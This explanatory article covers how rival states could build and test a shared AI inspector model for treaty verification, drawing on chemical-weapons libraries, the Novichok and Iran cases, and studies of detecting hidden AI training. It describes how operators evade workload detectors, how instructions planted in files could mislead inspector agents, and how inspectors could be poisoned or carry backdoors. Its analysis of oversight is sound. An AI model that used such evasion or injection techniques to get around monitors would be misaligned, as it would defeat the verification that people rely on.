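# Training and testing a shared violation detector without revealing secrets

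## What is a shared inspector model, and why is its data a problem?

A shared inspector model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that two rival parties, usually states, allow to examine both parties' confidential material, on the understanding that it reports only whether either has broken an agreed rule. The material could be a data centre's computing records, the questions an agency puts to a chatbot, or radiation readings from a warhead. The report could be a single word. The idea belongs to verification, which in arms control means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it. Most recent writing on the idea concerns a possible agreement to limit AI itself.

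*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a government will hesitate to restrain its own AI programme unless it can tell that its rival is doing the same, because one-sided restraint could leave it behind. Yet the evidence that would show this (models, training data, code) is what each government most wants to keep from the other. A human inspector is poorly suited to the task because she has to see enough to judge, and she will remember what she saw when she goes home. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists inspectors among the ways to check a foreign AI model, but warns that it may be hard to give them enough access while containing the security risk.

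With a model, the two sides can fix the possible outputs beforehand and wipe the machine afterwards. The fullest account of how this might work is a machine-learning paper, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), in which Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues propose that a capable model act as the trusted third party that rivals otherwise lack. Their simplest example is a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. The pair agree on a model, a written instruction for it, the form of the inputs (two whole numbers) and the only permitted outputs, "first" and "second". Each enters a number, and only one of those two words leaves the machine. Shumailov and colleagues also imagine a more secure version, in which the model is built into its own hardware and kept inside a metal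 cage that blocks radio signals. Both parties X-ray the hardware to compare it with the blueprints, and they erase its memory after each use.

Cryptographers can solve the millionaires' puzzle with mathematical proofs of secrecy, but they can't do this for a question such as whether a pile of documents shows a forbidden project, because nobody can write that question as an exact function. A model can attempt such questions, but with a weaker guarantee. Shumailov and colleagues describe the assurances of their scheme as heuristic. It needs a model that retains nothing and is capable and trustworthy enough for the job, as well as an enforced limit on what flows in and out. They consider all of these requirements only partly achievable at present. For instance, the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism to guarantee erasure, so an operator would have to isolate the machine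 and switch its power off and on between uses.

### Proposals so far

Scher and Thiergart's report surveys ways for countries such as the United States and China to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. One is a "mutually trusted AI system" that would test what another country's models can do. Thorough testing may require repeated experiments and some retraining, with direct access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No government would readily give a foreign official that access, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that the countries jointly build an "Evaluations Bot". Because both would help design it, each could satisfy itself that the bot is competent and has no backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) that might leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart treat the bot as one example of a wider class of AI systems that work through sensitive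 data and output only a harmless final result. In late 2024 they rated the feasibility of that class as medium and estimated that it would take one to four years to develop. They cautioned that a model capable enough for the task may not be trustworthy, and that models would have to resist jailbreaks (inputs crafted to make a model ignore its instructions) much better than they did at the time.

The same report describes a less ambitious variant, in which country X develops a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on its own. Country Y must run it on everything that goes into and comes out of its AI models. Y can confirm that the classifier can send back only "permitted" or "not permitted", but X hides the classifier's inner workings and individual verdicts so that Y cannot practise evading it. Anything the classifier rejects might go to a multinational committee isolated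 from outside networks. The classifier would be easier to build for a ban on all text about cybersecurity than for a ban on offensive cyber operations, which would require it to tell attack from defence.

A more detailed design came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a monitoring system for data centres. Devices on the network cables record the traffic and send the other side only commitments, which are cryptographic fingerprints that fix the data without revealing it. The other side later picks fingerprints at random, and the data centre's owner must feed the matching original data into a sealed evaluation environment on its own premises. Some checks there are mechanical, such as whether a model is on an approved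 list. Cankaya proposes "inspector agents" for the checks that require judgement, such as whether a model's answers amount to evidence of a forbidden use.

Cankaya could cite a few existing examples. Hausenloy and Li built a demonstration inspector from Claude, Anthropic's language model. It reads measurements from AI chips (power, utilisation, memory, clock speed, temperature) to judge whether they are training a model or running one, and how large the model is. It returns a verdict, a degree of confidence and the signals behind the verdict. Anthropic's own tool Clio analyses how customers use Claude and passes only high-level summaries to staff, and the company has deliberately not connected it to automatic enforcement. A protocol called Agentic Witnessing has a language model read private files and return one of four fixed answers. The demonstration comes from work on monitoring AI computing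 and Clio from an AI company's safeguards, and neither had to withstand a hostile state.

Cankaya lists three open problems. The first is robustness, because inspector agents must detect violations often enough and raise few false alarms while an adversary tries to mislead them, for instance by planting instructions to the inspector in the files it reads. The second is precision, where he asks whether classifiers gain as much from general progress in AI as the systems they are supposed to watch. The third is backdoors in the monitored systems, which a state might train to hide forbidden activity inside innocent-looking text. Scher and Thiergart raise a separate worry about a backdoor in the inspector itself.

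No rival states are known to operate such an inspector. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches in their report needed years of research first, and Baker and colleagues found that many of the relevant technologies had not been built or had not been tested under attack. The closest working examples Cankaya cites are CIVET and TRIS, two devices for inspecting nuclear warheads in arms control. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can examine, and it reduces secret detector readings to "go" or "no-go". TRIS uses custom hardware to perform one specific operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. Each does a narrow job on a single kind of measurement, and Cankaya concludes that three decades of work on electronics that both sides can trust failed at anything much more complex. A model that weighs evidence is far more complex, and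 its developers need examples to train it, or at least to test it.

### A running example

Suppose that two states, A and B, ban large AI training runs outside a list of declared sites. In training, a developer creates a model by adjusting its weights using huge amounts of data. The states might define "large" as thousands of AI chips working for several months, the threshold Baker and colleagues use for large-scale computing. Each state also has five sensitive facilities, such as weapons laboratories and intelligence computing centres, which contain many such chips and which the other side may not enter. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military installations for this reason, but A and B have not done so.

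The inspector model will read records from these facilities and report "violation" or "no violation". A record might be a week of the chip measurements that Hausenloy and Li used. To build the inspector, each state can offer fifty violation examples, ten from each of its five facilities. A violation example is a record of forbidden activity, labeled as a violation. Here, it is the trace of a large training run that took place before the ban or that the state staged to provide an example. The states also need compliant examples, which are records of permitted work such as weather simulations, small training runs, or everyday use of finished models.

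Developers train the inspector using standard machine learning. They give it a record, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the record resembles a violation. They compare the score with the record's label and adjust the inspector's weights slightly to bring the two closer. They repeat this for every record, passing through the whole collection many times, then choose a threshold and have the inspector flag every record that scores above it. The inspector learns whatever differences happen to separate the violation examples from the compliant ones. If all the violation examples came from weapons laboratories and all the compliant ones from commercial data centres, it might simply learn to recognise weapons laboratories. The compliant examples therefore have to come from sensitive places too, and they should include the permitted work that looks most like a violation.

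The violation examples should also include the tricks a state might use to avoid being caught. Work on monitoring AI computing shows how varied these can be. According to the post *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took one reading per second from graphics processors, the usual AI chips, and identified training with 98% accuracy across nine chip models and twenty families of evasion. The evasions included slowing the chips down, mixing training with harmless work, and making training look like another activity, such as cryptocurrency mining.

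An accuracy figure like 98% combines two kinds of error that have very different consequences. The detection rate is the share of violations that the inspector flags; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted cases that it wrongly flags. If 98% of the records in a collection are compliant, an inspector that never flags anything has 98% accuracy and a detection rate of zero. If A and B lower the threshold for flagging, they catch more violations but falsely accuse each other more often; raising it has the opposite effect.

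The detection rate on a single record need not be high to catch a months-long training run. Cankaya gives the formula for random checks. If a fraction *p* of the items is faulty and a perfect checker examines *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The same arithmetic applies to an imperfect inspector with repeated chances. If it flags each weekly record of a forbidden run with probability 0.3, then over twelve weeks it flags at least one with probability 1 − 0.7^12, or nearly 99%. This assumes that the misses are independent, which is optimistic because a disguise that works in the first week will probably work in the second. Scher and Thiergart reason similarly about their classifier, since a serious violation would need many queries to a model and finding even one of them would matter.

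There is much less room for error with false alarms. Ten facilities with one record a week produce 520 records a year, and a false-alarm rate of 2% would lead to about ten unfounded accusations. Cankaya expects a real system to screen millions of items a day, so the same rate would produce tens of thousands of unfounded accusations daily. He argues that a cheater who wants to stay hidden is deterred once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, exceeds the gain from cheating. But a flag doesn't show whether it was caused by deceit, a hardware fault or a misclassification by the software. False alarms will destroy the agreement if the states treat every flag as a breach, but if they get used to dismissing flags, a cheater can exploit that.

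Both rates are meaningful only if the developers measure them on a held-out test set, which is a set of examples kept out of training. Otherwise an inspector could score perfectly by memorising the examples. Holding examples out is difficult when there are only fifty. Records from one building resemble each other, so a fair test would set aside a whole facility, leaving State A forty examples for training and ten for testing. An inspector that misses a quarter of all violations would still catch all ten about once in eighteen tries (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). If State A kept all fifty for the test, it would have none left for training, and an inspector that misses one violation in twenty would still get a perfect score 8% of the time. A general-purpose language model such as the one in Hausenloy and Li's demonstration may need little or no special training for the task, but it still needs to be tested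 this way.

### Three demands on the data

A and B first need realistic examples. An inspector trained on one sort of record may fail on another, so the examples have to resemble the records it will check in the sensitive facilities. Scher and Thiergart touch on this when they discuss telling training from other work by outward signs such as power use. They expect this to be difficult against a determined state. They think it would be more feasible if the inspecting side had temporary access to the code, which would give it correctly labelled data of the right kind, but A would like to refuse that access.

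The second demand is secrecy, which the inspector's design only partly provides. The inspector reports one word, and its operators then erase what it read during the inspection. But they have to keep its weights for the next inspection, and the training examples shaped those weights. Before the inspector is used, somebody also has to assemble the examples, label them and look into the cases that it gets wrong. A's fifty records describe A's most sensitive buildings in operation, and none of the protections that Shumailov and colleagues describe for a finished model in use apply at this earlier stage.

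The third demand is that the side which did not supply the examples can check them. State B wants an inspector that catches A's violations, but A has an interest in one that misses them. A could supply clumsy violations that look nothing like what it would actually do, label them wrongly, or choose them to plant a weakness in the model, which machine-learning researchers call poisoning. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted the model for backdoors before its first use, but that vetting is a large part of the dispute between A and B.

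Any two of these demands are fairly easy to meet together, but meeting all three is hard. A could hand its raw records to B's engineers, who would then have realistic data they could examine closely, but they would also learn a good deal about A's laboratories. The two states could instead write a simulator together and generate thousands of violations from it. Both could read every line of the program and neither would reveal any secrets, but they would not know whether a real weapons laboratory behaves like the simulation. Or A could feed its genuine records into a sealed machine that trains the inspector and shows B only the result. The data would be real and would stay secret, but B would have only A's word that the fifty records are what A has labelled them.

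## What do examples of violations reveal, and to whom?

When State A hands over a week of chip measurements labelled "violation" from one of its weapons laboratories, the other side can also learn about A's own capabilities. Suppose the record covers 8,000 chips, and a reader estimates from their utilisation that each performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Multiplying by the 604,800 seconds in a week gives nearly 2 × 10^24 operations, so the reader knows how much computing A can bring together in that building. The record also proves that A can carry out the forbidden activity there.

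Compliant examples reveal how the supplier's lawful facilities work. For example, weekly records from an intelligence computing centre show how large the centre is, when it is busy and whether its work increases before a military exercise.

State B may also want to contribute examples of A's behaviour that it obtained by spying. These would reveal what B knows about A and, worse for B, how it found out. For example, if B contributed a record with one power reading per second from inside a sealed building, A's security service would know to look for a meter there.

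Finally, the full collection reveals which kinds of violation the inspector has never been shown. If none of the hundred examples is a training run split across several small sites, a state that knows this can infer that splitting a run this way is a promising way to cheat.

Nobody is known to have assembled such a collection for two rival states, so the evidence on all four disclosures comes from arms control. Chemical inspectors use a shared library of reference measurements that every member state can read. Nuclear inspectors have had to work with secret documents that some governments gave them about another state.

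### The chemical inspectors' library

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules, and Schedule 1 contains the most toxic known warfare agents and their immediate ingredients. Inspectors look for listed chemicals by passing a sample through a gas chromatograph, which separates its components, and a mass spectrometer, which breaks up each component and records the masses of the pieces. They identify each component by comparing the resulting pattern, or spectrum, with reference spectra in the OPCW Central Analytical Database, which held data on about 5,000 chemicals in the mid-2010s, according to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*. A match is not always a violation, because many listed chemicals have lawful uses, but the reference spectra do the job that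 violation examples would do for an inspector model.

According to an account by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an analyst in the early 1990s could find a chemical agent only by examining the whole data file in detail. In doing so, she could also identify other substances in the mixture, and from them a company's confidential processes. The United States and many other countries regarded this as a critical issue for accepting the treaty. In 1995 the NIST scientist Steve Stein began to develop a program, now called AMDIS, that compares each component with a library of agents and their ingredients and reports only the matches. It can also use the time a substance takes to pass through the chromatograph, which reduces false identifications.

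AMDIS is like a simple version of the shared inspector model, since it reads everything and reports very little. The OPCW acknowledges that this limits the analysis. Some companies insist on a restricted mode to protect trade secrets, and in this mode the analysts cannot use general spectral libraries and may be unable to identify everything in the sample. The OPCW also concedes that its database may lack the chemical a plant is making. If the on-site result is unclear, the inspectors can send portions of the sample to at least two outside laboratories. As a result, the hardest cases, which may be the ones the inspected company is most anxious about, are also seen by the most people.

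The library itself is hardly secret. The OPCW's laboratory and a network of designated national laboratories produce the spectra, outside experts validate them, and the member states' Executive Council approves them. During the 2021 round of additions, the OPCW (2021) offered member states copies of newly validated data on request. States could object to another batch before the Council approved it in July 2025, but the OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Scheduled Chemicals* (2025) records that none did. When it released version 28 of the database, the OPCW (2026) explained that member states can collect it on a disc or memory stick at the organisation's headquarters, or ask to download it.

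This openness means that no state has to take another's reference data on trust, but it also lets a government planning to cheat look up which chemicals the inspectors can recognise. Such a government can also veto the use of part of the library, because inspectors may use data on chemicals outside the treaty's lists only if the inspected state agrees, a rule that the OPCW repeated in 2026.

### Novichok and the missing spectra

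On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Just over a week later Britain said the poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents Soviet scientists were rumoured to have developed. The poison was not on the treaty's lists, which had not changed since 1997. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), by a former OPCW policy officer, is the fullest account of what followed.

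The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered long-standing rumours about these agents in 2011 and found nothing to confirm them then or in 2018. Published chemical structures contradicted one another, and there was no verifiable information on toxicity or detection methods. Kelle notes one important exception, a 2016 paper in which scientists at an OPCW designated laboratory published a mass spectrum of a substance they called a Novichok. They had made only enough to measure, and nobody could independently confirm that the name was right. Unlike the Salisbury poison, their substance also fell under a broad entry already in Schedule 2.

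The OPCW already had a working routine for adding data when the attack happened. Its *Lists of New Validated Data of Scheduled Chemicals* (2017), which the director-general sent to the Council nine months before the attack, mentions meetings of the validation experts in September 2016 and March 2017. But the additions that Kelle identifies as covering the new agents came only after the attack. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add several families of these chemicals to Schedule 1 from June 2020. The validation experts dealt with spectra of the new chemicals that September. The director-general sent the OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Scheduled Chemicals* (2021) to the Council in January 2021, and the Council approved them in March, three years after the poisoning. More followed in March 2022, and version 28 of the database, released in January 2026, includes data on the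 chemicals listed in 2019, though the name Novichok doesn't appear for them in any official OPCW document.

An analyst using the restricted mode in 2017 would therefore have been unlikely to find the Salisbury poison, because the software reports only what matches the library. The investigators in Salisbury could identify it because OPCW analysts may look for any chemical, listed or not, when investigating an alleged attack. Designated laboratories independently confirmed the structure that Britain had reported.

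The documents suggest that governments knew more than they shared, but they do not prove that any government kept a spectrum out of the database to protect a secret. Britain may have identified the agent quickly because its scientists had their own reference data, although a good laboratory can also work out a structure without it. In May 2018 the OPCW's director-general issued the *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018). Kelle reports that only Russia publicly acknowledged answering, and that it sent published papers and patents that had featured in its accusations against Western states. Others may have replied in confidence. The advisory board urged states to share what they knew while keeping the risk of spreading the weapons low. Diplomats often raised the same fear, and were worried about terrorists and other governments as well as each other.

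The Russian Federation's *Aide Memoire on Enhancement of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) gives another reason for the silence. It claims that several such chemicals were known in the early 1990s, and that states that knew of them did nothing because changing the lists could have delayed the treaty. Russia is a party to the dispute, but the claim is plausible, and if true, diplomatic convenience would be as much to blame as secrecy. The timing also suggests that the chemistry was not the main obstacle. The database had apparently gone decades without these spectra, yet validation experts were handling them within three months of the new listings taking effect.

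### What a single spectrum can prove

The same Russian paper shows what can happen to a state that does supply an example. In it, Russia asserts that the substance found in Salisbury was in the 1998 edition of NIST's general library of spectra, which is separate from the OPCW's database, and that the entry named a US Army research centre at Edgewood as its source. Russia says this "unambiguously" showed that the Americans had synthesised the substance. It also argues that Novichoks had been available to many Western laboratories since the mid-1990s, that nothing in the poison could identify the country that made it, and that work of this kind was a gross violation of the treaty.

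If the entry was as Russia described it, the first step of the argument is sound, since a measured spectrum requires a sample. The rest does not follow, because the treaty lets states make small amounts of listed agents for research into protection, and possessing a sample in 1998 does not show who attacked Skripal in 2018. Kelle also finds that the scientific papers and patents cited in this debate could not support the claim that Western states had invented Novichok. But an unsound accusation can still cause trouble. Twenty years after a country contributed to an ordinary reference library, its contribution became part of a case against it. State A has to expect its fifty records to be used the same way, even those of training runs that were legal at the time. Inspectors of nuclear warheads face a harder version of the problem, because measurements of a real reference warhead can disclose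 its design.

The proposals for changing the treaty's lists show two ways of handling this kind of disclosure. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two broad chemical families, which Kelle estimates to have about 3 × 10^11 possible members even before counting some of the variations. The specific chemicals they gave as examples had not appeared in the open literature on Novichoks, and critics objected that some might not be very toxic. Russia proposed much narrower groups with a handful of members each. Whatever the drafters intended, a reader learns less about which agents work from a family of 300 billion than from a list of seven. The broad version also leaves fewer gaps for a cheat to exploit. But it works only as a legal rule, because nobody can record reference spectra for 300 billion substances and the library that inspectors carry will always cover less than the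 ban does.

In August 2020, two months after the new listings took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories found a nerve agent that was on none of the lists, although its structure combined features of several chemicals that had just been added. There is no evidence that the poisoners chose it because it was unlisted, and governments may well have made it years earlier. But a state that wanted an unlisted agent would have known from the published amendment which chemicals were covered.

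### Iran and the "alleged studies"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not using their nuclear material to make them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) divides the agency's information into what a state reports about itself, what the agency collects through inspections and similar work, and everything else, including what states volunteer about each other. The agency compares these sources to find inconsistencies. Tips from national intelligence services matter most in the search for secret sites, because a state that is hiding a facility will not report it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an earlier system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

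In the 2000s several governments gave the IAEA documents about what it later called Iran's "alleged studies". According to World Nuclear News, in *IAEA: deadlock in Iran; closure in Libya*, the documents appeared to show that Iran was modifying a missile, planning an underground explosive test site and studying explosives suited to a nuclear weapon. They were like violation examples supplied by a rival, except that they went to people instead of a detector. The IAEA was supposed to examine them, put the allegations to Iran and reach a judgement.

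The IAEA could not show Iran everything it had. The *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* reported that much of the material had come only in electronic form and that the agency was not authorised to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forged. AFP's *IAEA urges Iran to come clean on alleged nuke warhead studies* (2008) reported Iran's protest that it had seen no evidence for the charges. On another occasion, Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, made a narrower complaint, telling AFP that Iran had been shown only "unauthenticated copies" and had no time to respond.

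If Iran was innocent, the refusal left it few ways to answer the charge. A government that has seen a document only on a screen can do little to examine the paper, signatures and file history, look for the supposed author or compare the document with its own archives. ElBaradei nevertheless asked Iran to explain which parts were factually correct, which were fabricated and which concerned work unrelated to nuclear weapons. The IAEA (2008) included the alleged studies among the questions Iran had to resolve before the agency could give assurances that Iran had no undeclared nuclear activities. In another statement to the board, ElBaradei asked the governments that supplied the documents to let Iran see them, and asked Iran for supporting information and access to documents and people.

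That second request created a disclosure problem for Iran, which would have to open its missile programme to show that work on a missile was conventional. Global Issues' *Nuclear Agency Demanding Iranian Missile Blueprints* (2009) reports that Iran's ambassador had objected in September 2008 to giving the IAEA national security secrets about missiles and other conventional weapons. The IAEA had proposed that Iranian experts discuss engineering reports on the part of the missile that carries the warhead. In the terms of an inspector model, Iran was expected to hand over compliant examples from its armed forces to refute a violation example that it could not examine.

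If the documents were genuine, Iran already knew what was in them, so the suppliers would have insisted on secrecy to protect their source. The journalist Gareth Porter, in an article for Common Dreams (2008), cites an unnamed American source who said that Washington withheld a letter with handwritten notes because Iranian security officers could have recognised the handwriting. Porter thought the documents doubtful, and nobody else can check his source, but a few handwritten words could plausibly have got an agent killed. If the documents were forged, showing them would have helped Iran to expose the forgery. International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged* reports that Soltanieh argued this in a letter to ElBaradei, claiming that the United States had handed over no originals because it had none.

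A supplier with genuine documents and a supplier with forged ones therefore both have a reason to refuse to show them, so an outsider cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the documents are genuine. The refusal in Iran's case did not show that Iran was innocent either. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. But for years the secrecy had given Iran a reasonable procedural complaint, which it could use whether or not the charges were true.

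### The rival, a secretariat or a machine

The chemical inspectors at the OPCW and the nuclear inspectors at the IAEA made nearly opposite choices about who may see what. The OPCW shows its reference data to every member state and uses software to restrict what its inspectors can see of the sample. The IAEA received reference material in confidence and asked the accused state to open its files. States A and B could choose either arrangement or combine them, and the same weekly record would reveal different things depending on their choice.

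If B's engineers receive A's raw records, they can do the multiplication at the start of this section and compare A's five facilities. They can also learn from the compliant examples when each facility is normally quiet, which would help in planning a cyberattack, and they see which evasions A has included. A sees B's fifty records too, so both know what the inspector has practised on. Each can then plan around those records, just as a government can plan around a chemical library that it has on disc.

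A joint secretariat, with analysts whom both sides accept, would keep the records away from B's engineers unless an analyst passed them on. It could also accept intelligence that B gathered by spying on A. The Iranian case shows the problem with using such intelligence. Suppose the inspector flags one of A's facilities after training on a stolen record, and A asks for the evidence. The secretariat might say only that the evidence concerns the third facility in the ninth week. If just four people in A had access to that week's measurements, A has a short list of suspects. If the secretariat says nothing, A can complain, with some justice, that it must defend itself against evidence it cannot see.

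Under the strictest arrangement, only a machine reads the records. B's engineers then cannot estimate A's computing power from them, and no analyst can be bribed to copy a file, although someone might later extract parts of the data from the finished model. Supplying a record still reveals something. If the treaty requires real violations and A delivers ten from each of its five facilities, B learns that all five have run large training jobs. The delivery would reveal much less if A could fill a fixed quota with either real or staged violations.

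Sealing the machine does little to hide the gaps from A, because A chose its own fifty examples and knows which of its tricks it left out. Only examples that A neither chose nor has seen can leave it uncertain about what the inspector recognises. B's secret intelligence would therefore be especially valuable to the inspector, but B still has to decide what to say when the inspector flags something and A demands an explanation.

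### Is any of this still secret?

One reply to these worries is that the rival's intelligence services already know most of what the examples would reveal. There is good evidence of this for large facilities. Baker points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He argues that disclosing the locations of data centres should be no harder to accept. A's ability to train a large AI model is probably no secret either, since B can see the models A's companies release, as well as the power lines and cooling plant in satellite images. A state that supplies a record of a large training run admits to much less than one that supplies the spectrum of a new nerve agent, which gives an AI treaty an advantage over a chemical one here.

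The reply is weaker for the details. Baker's own argument about inspecting AI chips depends on somebody first developing secure methods that protect the users' data. A building's location reveals much less than a second-by-second record of what happens inside it. Each side may also have only a rough estimate of what the other is doing, which a genuine record would replace with a measurement. Books and articles had discussed the Novichok agents for years before Salisbury, for example, yet the OPCW's scientists could not verify that any published structure was one of the rumoured Soviet agents.

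The reply also doesn't help B with its stolen records. A knows what it did, but it may not know that B knows, and B keeps its source only as long as A doesn't find out. Spying on A's facilities also wouldn't reveal the gaps in the inspector's training to either side beforehand, because those gaps don't exist until the two states put the collection together.

A sensible negotiation would therefore start with each state saying what it believes the other already knows. The states could perhaps openly exchange locations, approximate numbers of chips and the fact that a facility can train a large model. Precise measurements and anything that could expose a source need much stronger protection. The states would still have to negotiate carefully over what to share openly, because telling the other side that it already knows something confirms that it is true.

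## Can simulated or staged violations replace real ones?

The most direct way for A and B to keep their records secret is to make other examples and use those instead. They could calculate what a violation would look like, or draw one with the software that film and game studios use. Machine-learning researchers call these examples synthetic. The two states could also stage violations by carrying out the forbidden activity in a harmless or authorised setting and recording it. Where the records are text, a language model can write examples from a list of rules.

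Researchers have tried simulation, staging and rendering on problems similar to treaty verification, though never for an inspector shared by rival states. Their detectors often score well on examples like those they trained on, but the scores tend to fall, sometimes by more than half, on real data or on a kind of violation missing from training.

### Simulating nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, bans every nuclear explosion. Its monitoring stations can detect explosions equivalent to more than 100 tons of TNT anywhere in the world. But nuclear-armed states carry out much smaller experiments, in which they compress plutonium with conventional explosives inside a sealed underground vessel. They largely accept an American reading of the treaty that allows such an experiment if it does not start a self-sustaining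 chain reaction. In 2019 the United States accused Russia, and possibly China, of carrying out experiments that did start one.

*Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a classifier to arms control. Gamma rays from the debris of a nuclear test inside a vessel pass through the vessel's wall, so inspectors could measure them from outside months later. The classifier uses these gamma rays to tell whether the test's explosive yield was above an agreed threshold. All the examples of violations used in the research are simulated.

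Each product of nuclear fission emits gamma rays at its own energies. The researchers divide the strength of one of these signals by the strength of a plutonium signal, which largely removes the effect of how the debris has settled in the vessel. In simplified form the ratio is

*R* = *k* · *S* · *D* · (*r* + *cY*/*m*)

where *Y* is the yield, *m* is the mass of plutonium, *S* is the effect of the shielding, *D* is the decay since the test, *r* is the amount of the fission product present beforehand, and *k* and *c* are known constants. The inspectors want *Y*, but they may not know *S*, *D*, *r* or *m*. If the host had used twice as much plutonium and produced twice the yield, for example, *Y*/*m* would be the same. Shielding and decay affect each signal differently, so a classifier that sees many ratios at once can partly untangle them.

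The researchers used public inputs. Two open-source programs, OpenMC and ONIX, simulated how neutrons and gamma rays travel and how the materials change over time. The FREYA algorithm supplied the neutrons that plutonium emits spontaneously, and the gamma-ray energies came from the US National Nuclear Data Center's ENSDF tables. The researchers modeled the vessel's steel on a published US Navy document. They combined 1,000 yields with 11 waiting times, 6 wall thicknesses, 10 plutonium masses, 2 starting shapes and 5 measuring times. They then made ten versions of each result with different random noise, for a total of 66 million spectra.

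The researchers took 82 ratios from each spectrum and trained a classifier that combines many small decision trees. With the threshold at 1 kg of TNT, it was right more than 95% of the time for yields only 100 g above or below. Nearly all its errors were close to the threshold. When they set the threshold at 10 kg, the classifier missed 2% of 13 kg tests and wrongly flagged 13% of 9 kg tests. A second model estimated the yield, with an average error of 12.4%. The classifier suits a shared inspector better, because the host may regard the exact yield as a secret.

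All these figures come from simulated spectra. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues kept the ten noisy versions of each spectrum together, so that the classifier was never trained on one version and tested on another. But this evaluation cannot show whether a real explosion resembles the simulation, and they do not expect data from real tests to be readily available for training. They also point out that the training is the only part of the method that the verifying side fully controls, since the host chooses the plutonium, the vessel and the date. The training data can at least be public, and the researchers have published the ratios from 13.2 million of their spectra.

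That control is most useful if the simulations cover everything a host might do. When the researchers trained the classifier on a narrow range of yields, waiting times or wall thicknesses and tested it on a wider one, its performance dropped sharply, so they recommend broad ranges. They also tried giving the classifier the mass of plutonium as an extra input. This helped at higher yields, but an incorrect mass would make the classifier perform worse than it would without that input, and the inspectors might have to rely on the host for the figure.

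### Staging forbidden computing

A and B would find violations much easier to stage than nuclear inspectors would, because a small AI training run is harmless and anyone can rent the chips for one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 1,404 runs on ordinary graphics processors. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that were disguised. Another 352 runs used finished AI models, and 185 did lawful work such as scientific computing and video processing. Collecting the data took about 117 hours of chip time, which is trivial for a state.

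The detector uses nine kinds of measurement, including power, temperature and memory use, in 30-second windows. On runs it had not trained on, its overall accuracy was 98.2%, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. One chip produces 20,160 windows a week, so at that rate a chip doing only lawful work would be falsely flagged about 600 times a week.

A and B would therefore need a rule for combining the windows, such as flagging a chip only when most of its windows look like training. Even this might not be enough for a facility whose lawful work resembles training. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simpler method, based on how much calculation a chip does for each piece of data it moves, and found that 101 of 286 lawful configurations fell within the range typical of training.

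The two researchers developed their twenty families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the detector on each round's disguises before inventing new ones. A detector trained only on undisguised work caught some families every time and missed one completely. After training on examples of a family, it caught that family every time.

A real cheat would try something new, so the researchers also tested the detector on each family after training it only on the others. It caught 95.2% on average across eighteen families and 92.2% across all twenty. The other two were harder because their design drew on inside knowledge of an earlier version of the detector. The detector caught less than 90% in five of the twenty families, and only 42.6% in the worst. However, it caught at least 99.6% of every family that spread the training over several chips. This is encouraging for a treaty, since a large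 training run has to use many chips.

All these results hold only if the operator cannot falsify the measurements, which come from software on its own machines. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead measured electrical current with a probe clamped around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip, which an inspector could do without trusting the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering seventeen AI models and twenty-five other tasks. Their detector distinguished training, use of a finished model and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not trained on.

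They added 680 recordings of four disguises. When they withheld one disguise from training, the detector still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time, but it caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. When they instead withheld the AI model and trained the detector on every disguise, it caught 86% to 100% of the same difficult cases. Similarly, when Rahman and Tajdari withheld a type of chip, the detector was still more than 99% accurate. A detector trained on staged runs seems able to handle unfamiliar chips and AI models, and unfamiliar disguises seem to be the main difficulty.

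The two studies don't quite establish Gargiulo and Kulp's suggestion that their faster measurements make evasion substantially harder. Gargiulo and Kulp tested far fewer disguises than the earlier study, on one chip, and they quote 98.2% as the earlier study's result for withheld disguises, when it was the overall accuracy. They also raised detection of the difficult disguise to at least 98% with an extra rule, but they designed the rule after studying that disguise, so the figure is weak evidence about a disguise that nobody has studied.

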